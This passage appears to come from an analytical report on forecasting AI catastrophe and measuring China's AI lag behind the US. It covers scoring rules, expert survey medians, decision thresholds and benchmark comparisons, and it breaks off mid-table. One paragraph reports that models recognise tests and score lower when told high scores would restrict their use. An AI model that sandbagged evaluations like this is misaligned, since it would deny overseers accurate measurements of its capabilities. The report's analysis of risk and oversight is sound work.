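P(X ≥ c, if each has a 1% chance) ≤ α and P(X < c, if each has a 3% chance) ≤ α.

The binomial distribution gives the smallest n that meets both conditions:

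| Chance of a wrong choice | Events needed | Believe the 3% forecaster if at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 140 | 3 happen |
| 10% | about 310 | 6 happen |
| 5% | about 520 | 10 happen |

If 3% is correct, the better forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0291, only slightly better than the other's 0.0295. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes very low probabilities more severely when the event happens. That gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk, but the analyst would still need about 520 events to tell the two forecasters apart, because changing the score adds no information about how many disasters occurred.

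Correlation between events makes the test harder. If the correlation is 0.01, even an unlimited number of events would provide no more information than 100 independent ones, which is too few for even the loosest standard in the table. Tournament organisers could still collect forecasts of hundreds of unlikely, unrelated events, such as bank failures, coups and dam collapses in different countries. This would show which forecasters handle small probabilities well in general, but not whether they are right about an AI catastrophe.

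## Whether catastrophe probabilities should guide policy

In the ninth wave of LEAP, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists gave the probability that AI will directly cause a global catastrophe. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

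| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Panelists also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. One crash of an AI-controlled airliner could kill that many people. The median expert gave this event 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The threshold for the larger catastrophe, a tenth of the world's population, is more than 800 million deaths, or about 16 million times as many.

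Other studies use "catastrophic" for something in between. In the survey of 24 AI risks mentioned earlier, presented in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses qualified as catastrophic, and the probabilities cover only the period to 2030. An article from MIT Sloan describes the 18 risks with probabilities above 10% as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". An official who compared that 10% with LEAP's 1% for the same year might think the experts contradict each other, but they were answering questions about different events.

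### From two scenarios to one risk

A minister who wants a single figure for 2100 might average 2% and 10% and get 6%. This treats slow and rapid progress as equally likely and ignores everything in between. The correct rule for one respondent is

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(scenario) × P(catastrophe given that scenario),

where the sum covers every scenario, including moderate progress. The rule needs a probability for each scenario. LEAP's earlier 23% for rapid progress can't serve as one because, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, panelists were predicting how the panel would vote.

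Good scenario probabilities would not be enough either, because medians don't obey this rule. Here are three invented respondents, with only two scenarios to keep the arithmetic short:

| Respondent | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| C | 80% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |

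Putting the three medians into the formula gives 6%, more than twice the median overall risk. The 50% and the 2% come from B, and the 10% comes from A, so the result describes nobody's beliefs. Means have the same problem. The column means give 10.2%, but the mean of the overall risks is 12.8%, because C assigns both the highest chance of rapid progress and the highest risk if it happens.

An analyst should therefore calculate the overall risk implied by each respondent's answers before aggregating. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar approach to estimate how much of the total risk of global catastrophe this century comes from AI. It divided each panelist's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes, then took the median. For experts, the median was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

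If every panelist thinks that moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, and rapid progress at least as dangerous as moderate, then each panelist's overall risk lies between their answers for slow and rapid progress. The panel's median overall risk by 2100 must then lie between the published medians for those two scenarios, 2% and 10%, however likely the panelists think each scenario is.

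### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any specific probability of extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions, but governments have to justify their use of power. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, it owes an explanation to the companies and users who lose out, and citing a forecaster's number doesn't provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify the number.

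The first way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases, as when forecasters of a political crisis look at earlier crises. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for extinction from AI, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

This seems right, and even plentiful data may not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. But the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the probability a thousand times smaller.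 The objection has less force against LEAP's 62%, because forecasters of that smaller event can use industrial accidents and cyberattacks as precedents.

A forecaster could also deduce the probability of a catastrophe from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and can calculate what size of impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and governance. Some researchers use the number of computations in a human brain to estimate when AI will reach human level, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates rest on much less well-supported assumptions and don't address loss of control.

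Breaking the risk into steps doesn't supply the missing theory. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. The steps in an argument about AI catastrophe could be correlated in the same way. But intelligence agencies forecast wars without a theory of war like those in physics, so the lack of a theory is a decisive objection to using catastrophe probabilities only if expert judgment is also unreliable.

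That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guessing. They read the reasons XPT participants gave for their widely scattered answers and found speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that a good track record can't show whose guesses to trust, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimates of tiny risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does the same except when it is below 1%, when G says 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Showing with 95% confidence that F is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

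These numbers are so large mainly because, in this test, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred and forecast different events, so chance differences between the events hide the difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, about 110,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,100 if all the events also had true probabilities below 1%. A tournament could therefore detect a habit of overestimating small risks, but it would be very expensive.

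A good forecasting record on other subjects cannot show that the skill carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we would think if an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it. This part of their argument is much harder to answer than the part about scoring.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because believers are more likely to go into AI research and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal adds that people can overestimate a risk by trying not to sound overconfident. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

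Some evidence points the other way. The XPT's superforecasters gave a much lower extinction risk than its AI experts, and ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider possible reasons for underestimation, partly because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom.

One bias they suspect is that scoring rules lead an unsure forecaster to report the mean of her range, which may be well above the middle of it. This is not an error, because the mean is the right number for a decision. If she thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99%, then for her the disaster has a 1% chance.

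The argument about legitimacy succeeds against precise figures, because no forecaster can show a sceptical citizen why the risk is 3% and not 1%. It is strongest for bans and restrictions, and weaker for research or emergency planning, which cost public money but leave people free to build and use AI. It also doesn't settle what a government owes to people who reasonably think the risk isn't negligible and would bear the consequences if they are right.

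### Three replies

A government that refuses to use a probability still makes an implicit judgment about the risk. If it turns down a precaution, it acts as if the risk were too small, or the precaution too ineffective, to justify the cost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the Korean AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both institutes have limited resources, and to divide them they need some view of which dangers matter most, even if nobody writes down a number.

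Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they leave the argument for that claim to a later essay. A reader asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether a policy shouldn't also do well if the risk is high. Their burden-of-proof argument partly answers this by explaining why a government might demand more evidence for a ban than for doing nothing, but the claim that a ban would increase the risk also needs evidence.

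A second reply is that disagreements are easier to see when people state their probabilities as numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried and sceptical groups gave probabilities that were more than a hundredfold apart. They could both have signed a statement that the risk "deserves serious attention" without noticing this difference.

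Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people turn the numbers back into vague impressions. For example, Lina Khan called her own 15% estimate of doom optimistic while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. Public estimates also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN that anyone giving such a number is making "a wild guess". But much of this confusion comes from quoting numbers without saying what event they refer to or by what date, and a panel can specify both.

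The third reply is that a government often doesn't need a precise probability. A range is enough if every value in it leads to the same choice.

### When a range is enough

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost 200 units and that a precaution costing 1 unit would halve its probability. If the probability without the precaution is p, the expected saving is 0.5 × 200 × p, or 100p. The precaution is worth taking if 100p is more than 1, which means p is above 1%.

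| Estimate | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2% | 2 | +1 |
| 10% | 10 | +9 |

Two advisers who put the risk at 2% and 10% should both recommend the precaution, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five. If they put it at 0.1% and 2%, their disagreement would affect the decision, because those estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold. LEAP's medians for 2100 are 2% and 10%, so a government that trusted the panel and faced this choice could act without deciding how likely rapid progress is.

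The general threshold is

p* = cost / (share of the loss prevented × loss).

Each of the other quantities can matter as much as the risk. If the precaution prevents only 5% of the loss, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If it makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, it isn't worth taking at any probability. People arguing over such a policy may therefore be disagreeing about whether it works, even when both sides quote extinction probabilities.

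A headline probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid that humanity would certainly deflect. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be a terrible mistake. The reader doubted that anyone could define a similar "no precautions" case for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. LEAP's scenarios don't solve this problem. AI progress might be slow because of a government policy or because the technology proved harder than expected, and the risk could differ between those two cases. MIT's pair of scenarios, with and without extra countermeasures, comes closer to what the formula needs.

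The cost of a precaution includes any benefits it delays. In LEAP's tenth wave, panelists forecast what rapid AI progress might bring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions over a million fewer deaths from disease and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. If giving up some of these benefits raised the cost from 1 unit to 5, the threshold would be 5%, and the advisers at 2% and 10% would no longer agree.

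Narayanan and Kapoor see the greatest danger in how the loss is estimated. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make the loss so large that the threshold is practically zero. Any precaution that might work then seems justified, however small the probability of catastrophe. Pascal's wager uses similar reasoning to recommend belief in God on the slightest chance of an infinite reward. A government can avoid this by counting only losses to people now alive. But even then, they warn, a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development, though no method supports the 1% figure. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for drastic and irreversible measures than for inexpensive ones.

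### Three decision rules

Now add another option to the example. The government spends 0.2 units on preparations and tests of new AI systems, and buys the precaution only if the tests find a dangerous capability. Suppose that the tests would give a warning in time in 80% of the cases where a catastrophe would otherwise follow, and a false alarm in 10% of the rest. The expected total of costs and losses is:

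| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Act now | Prepare and wait for a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 11.0 | 12.4 |

Each option is best at one of the three probabilities, so a government that minimizes expected loss has to settle on a single figure. If it weights the three estimates equally, their mean is about 4%, and acting now has a slightly lower expected loss than waiting (5.0 versus 5.2). This rule uses all the information, but the choice depends on weights that are hard to defend.

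A robust choice is an option that does reasonably well across the whole range of probabilities, so it doesn't require weights. One version picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best one at the same probability. Between 0.1% and 10%, the largest regret is 9.0 for doing nothing, 0.9 for acting now and 1.4 for waiting, so the government should act now. Between 0.1% and 2%, the largest regrets are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2, in the same order, so it should wait. Somebody still has to decide whether to include the 10% estimate, which was much of the original dispute.

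Waiting for a warning makes the decision depend on what AI systems can do, and it's easier to explain to the public than a panel's guess. Several AI companies have made "if-then commitments" to adopt specific safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. The tests are the weak point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that in some experiments they scored lower after being told that a high score would restrict their use. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous cases, the total for waiting at a 2% risk would rise from 2.7 to 3.3, and acting now would be better.

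A trigger also works only if a government responds in time. LEAP's median expert gives a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

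### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is meant to inform governments without recommending policies. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor was in the writing group, though the report doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views.

The report's section on loss of control gives no combined probability. It says that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be extreme. It traces the disagreement to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. According to the report, current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in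 relevant areas.

The report does use forecasters' probabilities for AI progress. In a pilot study it cites, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. The report also presents four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030, ranging from stagnation to AI that matches people at cognitive tasks. It calls all four plausible without estimating how likely each is, and concludes that governments need contingency plans for several of them.

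This approach accommodates most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. It gives officials reasons they can repeat in public and shows which evidence would change the assessment. But "some experts" could mean two people or half the field, and "plausible" could mean 0.1% or 10%. In the example above, doing nothing is the best choice at 0.1% and by far the worst at 10%. Officials would be better served by seeing the range of experts' probabilities for each of the report's three questions, and how many experts gave very low or very high answers.

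Reviews of the evidence can also be falsely reassuring. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, and recommends that policymakers treat this as a baseline for monitoring, "not a risk ceiling". Evidence of a danger may be weak because the risk is low, or because the risk is higher but researchers don't yet know how to measure it.

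## Measurements and forecasts of a rival's AI progress

An expert panel's date for AGI applies to the whole world, but a government assessing one country needs to know how good that country's released and unreleased AI models are, how widely people there use AI, and how good its models will be in a few years. Anyone can test released models, but outsiders can count only part of the country's AI use, and they need expert judgment to assess unreleased and future models.

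NIST, the US standards agency, similarly lists rivals' AI capabilities and the adoption of foreign AI systems as separate subjects for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess. Most published measurements compare the United States and China.

### Estimates of the lag between released models

China's lag in AI is usually measured by how many months ago the best US models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Epoch AI calculates this lag from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

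CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures only skill at cyberattacks. It compares closed US models with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. It estimates the Chinese models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This range excludes V4 Pro's result in a simulated attack on a company network. V4 Pro got less far than a US model that was seven months older and not the best of its time, so its lag on that test was more than seven months.

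In Stanford University's annual AI Index, by contrast, the best US model was only 2.7% ahead, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

Chinese experts disagree about how close China is to the US in AI. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says the gap shrank from two or three years to two or three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. His earlier figure doesn't fit Epoch AI's data, which show a lag of no more than 14 months since 2023. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, calls Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, also of Tsinghua, thinks China still has to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture.

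Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The report puts the lag at 3 to 12 months. The Chinese editors warn that it reflects a hawkish American view and not objective fact.

| Estimate | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Best model from each country | 2.7% |
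| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Two open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| US think tank, in Huxiu | by September 2026 | Policy report | 3 to 12 months |
| Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | October 2026 | Personal judgment | 2 to 3 months |

In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models lag US models by six to seven months. He wrote that the lag could grow to nine months, with Chinese developers under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying from US models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. Both figures probably come from the same index, which would make them a single measurement.

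### From scores to months

To calculate a lag, an analyst first needs a common scale. CAISI gets one from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The analyst estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The ECI uses a similar statistical model.

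The next step is to find the date when the leader had the follower's score. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scores 145.3 on the ECI. No record-holding US model had exactly this score, so the analyst has to choose how to match them:

| Match Qwen3 with | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The last US record it equalled (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.0) | 25 March 2025 | 4.0 months |
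| A straight line between the two records | 4 April 2025 | 3.7 months |
| The next US record (OpenAI's o3, 146.8) | 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |

Epoch AI uses the first method and treats scores within one point of each other as equal. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) prefers to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The result then depends less on individual release dates, but this method can hide a real change of pace. For Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, the trend lines give a lag of 6.1 months, while matching it with neighbouring US models gives 4.4 to 5.3 months.

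The lag also grows between releases. Chinese developers did not clearly improve on Qwen3's score in the rest of 2025, so by Epoch AI's method the lag rose from four months in July to almost nine by mid-December. A single Chinese release could have cut it by months. A trend in the lag therefore means little unless it covers several releases from each country.

The scores are also uncertain. Qwen3's interval runs from 141.9 to 148.4. At the lower end, Qwen3 would match only OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, a lag of seven months. At the upper end, it would beat o3, and the lag would be about three months or less.

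All these figures look backward. A government may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the gap is G points, and the best scores rise by u points a year in the leading country and c points a year in the following one, then

- months since the leader had the follower's present score = 12G/u
- months until the follower has the leader's present score = 12G/c.

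Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a follower 8 points behind is where the leader was about seven months ago. If the follower improved by 10 points a year, it would need almost ten months to reach the leader's present level. In scaling01's data, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but the Chinese trend line would not reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after that model's release.

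Converting between points and months works only if progress is steady. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind the best closed ones, but only four months behind on average. This may be because the leading models improved in jumps. Just after a jump, the follower is many points behind, even if it has matched the model that held the record the day before.

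### Benchmarks, tuning and release dates

CAISI's results for V4 Pro range from equality to a gap of 39 points, depending on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, non-public tasks) | 46% | 79% |
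| PortBench (software, non-public tasks) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 71% |

An analyst who tested only mathematics would conclude that China had caught up. Scores near 100% also have little room to differ. On the science questions, 90% and 96% are only six points apart, but the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 and 24 to 1.

CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two. CAISI's figure is more credible as a measure of general ability because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit a conclusion, and two of them use tasks that developers have not seen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that the gap is widening in CAISI's data but roughly constant on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company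 that tests models.

Measurements of a rival's progress can vary a lot even for a single model, such as Kimi K3. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Kimi K3 went straight to first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. scaling01 puts it about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on the ECI.

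The gap was much wider on attack skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in an average of 20. None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks covered cybersecurity.

Percentage gaps are especially hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba, a difference of 3.6%. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the difference to 2.2% without any change in the models. Arena scores are based on the formula for chess ratings, under which a 54-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. The models are close by this measure, but voters comparing answers may not notice which model would do better on a task lasting several hours.

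China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI at about 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. In November, according to Ahmed, the Artificial Analysis index was 65 for the United States and 47 for China, so China's score was 28% lower. An official who saw only one of these percentages could easily misjudge the gap.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or train it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of using distillation to extract capabilities from US models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. If it helps a lot, the present lag depends partly on access to US models and could grow if US companies cut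 off that access.

Release dates add another error, because a developer may finish a model long before the public sees it. The lag between finished models is

lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the leader releases a model three months after finishing it and the follower releases one a month after finishing it, a seven-month gap between the releases means a nine-month gap between the finished models. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that US companies were holding back their best models in July, which would have made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

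Most lag estimates also leave out how many copies of a model a country can run. UK AISI gave every model the same limit on the text it could process, but at list prices a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A fixed budget would therefore cover about 70 times as many runs with V4 Pro. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, ten more would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

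The United States as a whole has much more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to one. Even if the two countries had equally good models, the US would have more capacity to use them.

### What a rival has not released

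Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, as saying that China may well have very good models that it keeps private. It also reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, estimates the US lead at six to nine months. Tests of released models can't settle whether Stamos is right, because they set only a minimum for what China has.

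A rival's computing power sets a rough upper limit on its AI progress, because training and running a much stronger model would probably take a large number of chips. But a rival can hide chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China.

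These figures narrow the possibilities, but an expert still has to judge how efficiently Chinese developers use their chips and how long they keep a finished model to themselves. Such judgments are hard to score because the truth may stay secret for years.

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, by the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus, includes a question on whether the US "and/or" China will have built a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, according to what is public in 2038. The ten-year delay gives secrets time to come out, but some won't. A forecaster who thinks the event is 40% likely, and that it has a 50% chance of becoming public if it happens, should answer 20%. An official who read that as the probability of the event would think it half as likely as the forecaster does. Because of the "and/or", a "yes" could also come from the United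 States alone, so the answer isn't a probability for China.

### How widely a rival uses AI

Usage data are plentiful but cover only parts of the market. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 85 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models work with. This shows that the model is popular with developers, but OpenRouter's customers can be anywhere, so the figure is weak evidence about use within China.

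On revenue, by contrast, Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Low prices explain part of the difference. According to Huxiu's translation, prices for Chinese models on OpenRouter are as low as one-seventeenth of those for comparable US models. Neither revenue nor token counts include use of open-weight models that people download and run on their own machines.

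User numbers are closer to what a government wants to know. According to 80,000 Hours, the chatbot of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. But people may use a chatbot only for everyday tasks, and the total doesn't show whether factories, banks or the army rely on AI. Surveys of firms could measure some of this directly, but assessing military use would still require intelligence and expert judgment.

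A rival's AI use, resources and ability are easy to confuse. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep hearing that China is about to win. She thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few examples for the whole picture. For example, Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index puts China ahead in top research papers and robots. Those figures may matter a lot for the economy, but they don't measure the lag between the two countries' best models.

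### Forecasts about the rival

The clearest published forecast comes from Sentinel, a group of forecasters that follows global risks. It gave a 73% chance (range 65% to 80%) that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on the ECI, about the level of Anthropic's Fable 5, by March 2027. The question specifies a country, a published index and a date, so the forecasters can score it soon after that date.

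In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters had given 15 December 2026 as their average date for an open-source model as good as Mythos, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. When a reader asked whether they had since become more sceptical, Sentinel replied that the two forecasts seemed consistent. This is plausible, because an event that forecasters expect around December should be well over 50% likely by March. The questions also differ, since one is about open-source models and the other is about Chinese models.

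A trend line is a useful comparison, as it was for the XPT's forecasts. scaling01's line for China reaches 161 points around 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from late December to mid-June. That implies roughly even odds by early March for a slightly harder target than Sentinel's, so Sentinel's 73% is somewhat higher than the trend suggests but not far from it. The band covers only uncertainty about where the line lies, not the chance that a new policy or a chip shortage changes the trend.

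Longer-term forecasts depend on the choice of index, and extrapolation can't show which forecast is right. When scaling01 extends the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI they never do.

Sentinel told a reader that chips are the main thing that could stop Chinese AI progress from continuing on trend. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Experts who are asked about China's models in 2028 should therefore give one forecast that assumes tighter export controls and another that assumes looser ones.

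The subject has received less attention on public forecasting sites. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks how large the US lead will be on several benchmarks on 1 January 2027. It had 11 forecasters in November 2025, compared with about 1,900 for the site's question on the first general AI system. With so few, one or two new forecasters could move the median noticeably. The question compares the US with every other country combined, so its answer is the US lead over China only on benchmarks where China is second.

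The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly called INFER, combines forecasts from RAND's analysts and an outside community, and chooses topics with US government agencies. One topic is which countries will lead in AI research, microelectronics, software development and skilled workers. Splitting the competition this way is sensible because a country can lead in one area and trail in another. But each area needs its own definition of "lead". Even within research, counts of papers, citations and top researchers could each put a different country first.

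## Using the estimates in a national assessment of a rival

A published forecast, such as Sentinel's 73% for a Chinese model by March 2027, is one input to a national assessment. Government analysts also have satellite photographs, intercepted messages, trade records and their own tests of released models. They must combine all this into a judgment a minister can act on, and tell the minister how far to trust it.

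### Likelihood and confidence

American and British intelligence analysts give a forecast both a likelihood, which is the probability that the event happens, and a confidence level, which rates the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about a rival's secret laboratory might also answer 50% to a question about it, but only with low confidence.

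The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets out the American rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) includes a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
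| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
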